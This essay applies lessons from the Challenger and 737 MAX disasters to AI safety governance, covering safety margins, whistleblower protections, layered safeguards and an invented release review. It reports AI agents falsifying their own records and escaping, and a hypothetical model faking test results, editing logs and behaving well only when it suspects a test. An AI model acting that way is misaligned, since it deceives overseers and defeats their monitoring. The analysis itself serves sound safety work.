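The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. Thiokol's engineers had one worrying cold flight and a few laboratory tests, which weren't enough to show whether Challenger's seals would hold, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that, as a colleague put it, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Feynman pointed out that they could never have done so. Only one of the six joints failed on Challenger's last flight, so a proof that they would all fail in the cold would have been wrong.

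Those who want to launch can bear the burden of proof without having to prove that there is zero risk. Thiokol's engineers wanted to stay within the temperatures at which boosters had already flown, and early that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. An AI developer might need months to collect the missing evidence, so the same rule could cause a much longer delay. But the developer should do this work because it has the model, the training records and most of the staff who could investigate.

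A developer could appear to follow the rule by submitting test results that a misaligned model would also produce. So the rule still applies to AI deployment, but clean test results can't satisfy it.

### A crack is not a margin

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman objected to how NASA calculated its safety margin. On the cold flight of January 1985, gas had eroded a seal to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

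Suppose that an AI agent gets past two of its developer's three barriers and the third stops it. Each barrier should have stopped the agent, so two have failed, and nobody can count on the third next time without knowing why it held. The developer would therefore be wrong to report that its safeguards worked with one barrier to spare. Months of work without incident are some evidence about how safely the same model will do the same job, but repeated near misses over that time would be evidence that something is wrong.

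### Limits that measure the right thing

Mulloy complained that the engineers were trying to create a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing criteria. He was right that no limit existed for the temperature of the joints. If NASA had agreed on a limit months earlier, the engineers could have pointed to it instead of arguing for a new one.

The motor had a 40°F limit, but Mulloy applied it to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called this asinine because such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. The motor could therefore meet the limit even if its seals were below freezing.

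An AI developer can make the same mistake by relying on an average honesty score. If a model falsifies one report in 10,000, the score will hardly change, however serious that report was. It would be better to set the limit on the number of falsified reports.

People can also loosen a limit by redefining failure. Feynman found that the FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, whereas NASA had come to count only a blade that broke completely. By NASA's definition, no shuttle engine had failed. An AI company could similarly start counting only the successful attempts to get around a safeguard.

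The six waivers of the O-ring constraint never reached the two most senior levels of the launch review. The booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so NASA's tracking system did not pass reports of it upwards either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers document each decision to trade safety against something else, with the reasons. Aviation already requires records that let an auditor trace software throughout its life. The paper also cites a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owners negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one. By the same reasoning, an AI company might not be able to defend skipping a precaution by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

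### Where an objector can go

The objections to Challenger's launch had only one route upwards. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, testified that he decided not to take them to the next level. Late that night he and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, because rough seas might delay the ships that recovered the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said the O-rings were a matter for his own level, which had resolved it. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, replied that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

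At the end of the conference call, after Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. People who have just lost an argument may not want to restart it in front of the managers who overruled them, so an open invitation to object is a poor substitute for a separate way to raise objections. McDonald kept arguing afterward, but officials at the launch site told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views as advice. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the commission to the call.

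Staff at AI companies have had similar trouble. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

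The letter also concerns three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the dispute may lead other employees to think that talking to safety researchers elsewhere is risky.

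California's SB 53 gives employees of AI companies some legal protection when they report problems. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of the law to the authorities, including a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Employees whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents can also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief the board every quarter. Engineers could have used a channel like that to get the O-ring objections past Reinartz, though probably not in the one night before the launch.

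The law has large gaps. It doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a private research group such as Redwood.

Federal law is weaker still. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and few AI dangers qualify. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A Senate bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific"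 danger even if the danger breaks no law, and a version that senators proposed in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill would cover contractors too. As of August 2026, Congress had passed neither.

Protecting whistleblowers is also of limited use if nobody competent receives their reports. NASA's engineers had managers who were familiar with O-rings, but AI company employees may lack a comparable audience in government. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, though people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more doubtful than their colleagues.

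### What operators should know

The pilots' manual for the MAX should have described MCAS. The equivalent document for an AI model would tell customers what it can do without asking, what bad behavior its developer has found, and how to stop the model. This lesson is about the developer's honesty with its customers, so it applies whatever the machine is like. Developers do have to be careful about where they publish the details, because a description of an AI monitor might end up in a later model's training data, a risk that didn't exist with MCAS. They can give such details to operators privately.

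### Reports the system cannot rewrite

Under SB 53, a model's deception can be a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. According to LawAI, the model must deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring, it must do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a member of the US House introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities too.

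A reporting deadline doesn't make the report accurate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had begun to put false entries in their own records, so a company could unknowingly pass on a false account. A developer should therefore write its report from logs that the model can't access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes the related point that someone who trains a model further can remove the safeguards inside it, but controls on the platform that runs it can survive.

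Good records also let developers test their fixes. Constantin reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those monitors after learning about the attack, so the replay doesn't show that they would catch a different one. If OpenAI shared the records, other developers could test their own monitors on them, much as airlines learn from one another's accidents.

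### Backups with different weaknesses

How much extra safeguards reduce risk depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, it is 10 per cent, the same as with one safeguard.

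To see which case AI is closer to, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and work with the way companies already train models. In one, people rate the model's answers; in another, an AI rates them; in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

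- The model's abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- The model learns to deceive its trainers early in training.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly elsewhere.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The model learns something dangerous from its alignment training, such as behaving well only in situations like those it trained on.

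A developer that used all three might think it had three layers of protection, but early deception could get through every one.

Other combinations, such as AI debate with representation engineering, look better because each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies, but they might collude. Collusion doesn't affect representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. However, a model that learned to deceive early might still fool the researchers. Both techniques remain vulnerable if alignment training teaches a model something dangerous, and nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

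These ratings are judgements, not experimental results, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. In their table, they rate one technique, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results, as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards around a finished model, which may have different weaknesses from training techniques. Even so, the comparison suggests that before adding a safeguard, a developer should list what could defeat the existing ones and choose one that would not fail for the same reasons. If one AI already rates the model's answers, adding a second would help little, but limiting what the model has permission to do may help a lot.

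### People as the last safeguard

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Pilots had too little time, and before the first crash they didn't know the system existed. The Ethiopian crew in the second crash did know about it but still could not regain control. So an operator needs enough time to act, enough understanding to choose the right action, and a control that works.

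AI companies also rely on people to approve an agent's actions or respond to an alarm. The agents in the July attack sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about six days. One person spending ten seconds on each item would have needed 194 hours, but six days have only 144, and ten seconds is hardly enough to spot a disguised plan. An automatic monitor can pick out a few messages for a person to read, but then the person depends on the monitor to pick the right ones.

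When an agent escaped at OpenAI in September, someone acknowledged the alarm three minutes after it went off, but the automatic shutdown failed. That person had time to act and presumably understood the alarm, but had no working control. An agent should have to stop and wait for a person before any action that people can't undo, and that person should have evidence besides the agent's own summary. If the work moves too fast for such a check, the developer shouldn't count the person as a safeguard.

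### The two lessons that fail

Learning from disaster worked for the shuttle and the 737 MAX because people could still investigate, ground the other craft and make repairs. A serious AI disaster might make any of these steps impossible. Developers can still learn from small failures and should study them closely, but they can't plan on surviving a catastrophe and learning from it.

People had good reason to be reassured by clean tests of the redesigned shuttle boosters. NASA fired them on the ground, once with deliberate flaws in the seals, and a rocket motor can't perform better because it is being tested. But a model that can recognise tests could pass a thousand of them while barely changing its developer's estimate of the danger.

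### Should AI companies do worse than NASA and Boeing?

NASA failed with Challenger even though it could photograph the burnt seals, and Boeing failed with the 737 MAX even though it had a regulator. This might suggest that AI companies will do worse, since the faults in their systems may be hidden and their regulators are weaker.

Challenger and the MAX are famous because they crashed, so we can't use them to estimate how often organisations ignore warnings of a serious fault. Suppose that 100 organisations found such a fault before launch and 98 of them stopped to repair it. We would hear about the two that went ahead. We would hear about the same two accidents if only three organisations had found a fault and two had gone ahead, even though the share ignoring the warning would be 67 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

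To find a failure rate, someone has to count the successes too. Feynman cites Louis Ullian, a range safety officer who did this for solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. A similar count for AI companies would list every serious internal warning and how the company responded. OpenAI's recent record alone would include both outcomes, since it carried on after warnings in June and July and paused training in September.

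Knowing the rate for NASA and Boeing would not settle the matter, because AI companies might respond better to the faults they find. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aerospace company notices 95 per cent of its serious faults and deals with 80 per cent of those, or 76 per cent of the total. An AI company that noticed only 60 per cent would deal with a smaller share even if it dealt with every fault it noticed. But if it noticed 85 per cent and dealt with 95 per cent of those, it would deal with about 81 per cent of the total. Many AI companies employ people specifically to look for misalignment, while Boeing did not look for dangers in MCAS with nearly as much suspicion.

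The Challenger and 737 MAX accidents show that skilled engineers with good evidence of danger can still fail to stop a launch. An AI company therefore can't cite the quality of its staff as proof that it would stop an unsafe launch.

### Whether the lessons need the accidents

A sceptic might say that the surviving lessons are common sense, since we don't need to study Challenger's O-rings to know that a developer should show its product is safe.

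But NASA had already written most of these lessons into its procedures. Thiokol certified in writing that the boosters were ready to fly, and the certificate didn't mention the O-ring problems. NASA's rules required managers to report critical problems to their superiors, but left Reinartz to judge whether this one was critical. Marshall placed a constraint on launches, but a single project manager could waive it. These details are more useful than the general advice because an AI company can check its own procedures for the same weaknesses. It can check whether its certificates must list known faults, who decides that a problem is serious enough to report, and whether the person under pressure to release a model can also waive the limit on releasing it.

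Knowing the details of an accident is not enough to prevent a similar one either. NASA studied Challenger for years and then lost Columbia in a similar way. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that a woman at a NASA lunch afterwards burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

The sceptic is right that companies can learn many of the same lessons from other industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that formal compliance had let people in Japan's nuclear industry overlook uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A company that already follows good nuclear practice may learn little more from Challenger about how to run a review, and it cannot learn from either case how to detect a deceptive model.

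### A release review

Suppose that a developer wants to release a model that works for days at a time inside customers' computer systems. During two million tasks of trial use, a monitor finds one in which the model ran some software tests, saw three fail, reported that all had passed and edited its log to match. (This case and all its numbers are invented.)

One task in two million sounds negligible, but it could be strong evidence about the model. Suppose the reviewers had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was misaligned. They estimate that half of misaligned models would show a sign like this during the trial, and that 5 per cent of aligned models would appear to, perhaps because of a confusing instruction. The chance that this one is misaligned is now

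(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

The head of the product has to make the case for release. The chair of the review works outside the product group and can refuse the release. Before seeing any results, the reviewers write down what they will ask and which answers would make them refuse. Any one of the answers in the last column is enough to refuse.

| Question | Evidence the reviewers accept | The answer is no if |
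|---|---|---|
| What did the model do, and why? | Logs from a machine it could not reach, and the training records | The logs have gaps, or nobody can find a likely cause |
| How many cases did the monitor miss? | A search by auditors who have practised on planted cases | The auditors miss more than a fifth of the planted cases |
| Did the repair work? | Situations that the engineers did not use in training | The model probably still falsifies records in more than 1 per cent of runs |
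| Does it behave well only when it suspects a test? | The same situations with its test awareness suppressed, and a control | Falsification rises clearly above the control |
| Can people stop it? | An unannounced drill with the automatic shutdown disabled | Any copy is still running after 15 minutes |

The outside logs are complete and show the model editing its own log. The training records show that an automatic grader had rewarded reports of passed tests without checking them, which may be the cause. The auditors find 36 of the 40 planted cases, which is good enough, and 11 real cases besides the original, for a total of 12. If real cases are no harder to find than planted ones, there were about 13 real cases in all.

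The engineers correct the grader and retrain the model. It then falsifies a record in one of 500 new situations, so the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate in such tests is below 1 per cent. The drill also goes well, and the last copy stops after 11 minutes.

Then the reviewers suppress the model's awareness of being tested and run the 500 situations again. The model falsifies records in 24 of them, compared with 2 in the control run, which leaves its test awareness intact. The answer is no, because the retraining seems to have taught the model mainly to behave well when it suspects a test.

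The head of the product objects that a rival will release a similar model in three weeks, and that the model completed two million tasks without harm. But it did those tasks before it was retrained, and the developer had no way of knowing what it would have done with a customer's systems. The head of the product then asks the doubters to show that the new model will hurt someone. The chair rules the question out because it would put them in Lund's position the night before Challenger's launch, when he was trying to prove that the launch was unsafe.

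The refusal covers ordinary use inside the company as well as release, but researchers can keep studying the model in a sealed environment. The original incident happened outside a test and interfered with monitoring, but the reviewers can't agree on whether it materially raised the risk of catastrophe. They still report it to California within 15 days of its discovery, without waiting for the review to finish.

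If the chief executive overrules the reviewers, the waiver must give the reason and an expiry date, and the board and the outside auditor must receive it before anyone deploys the model. If the chief executive doesn't overrule them, the engineers go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Because the engineers now know how the reviewers suppressed the model's test awareness, a team from outside the company designs a new version of that check for the next model.
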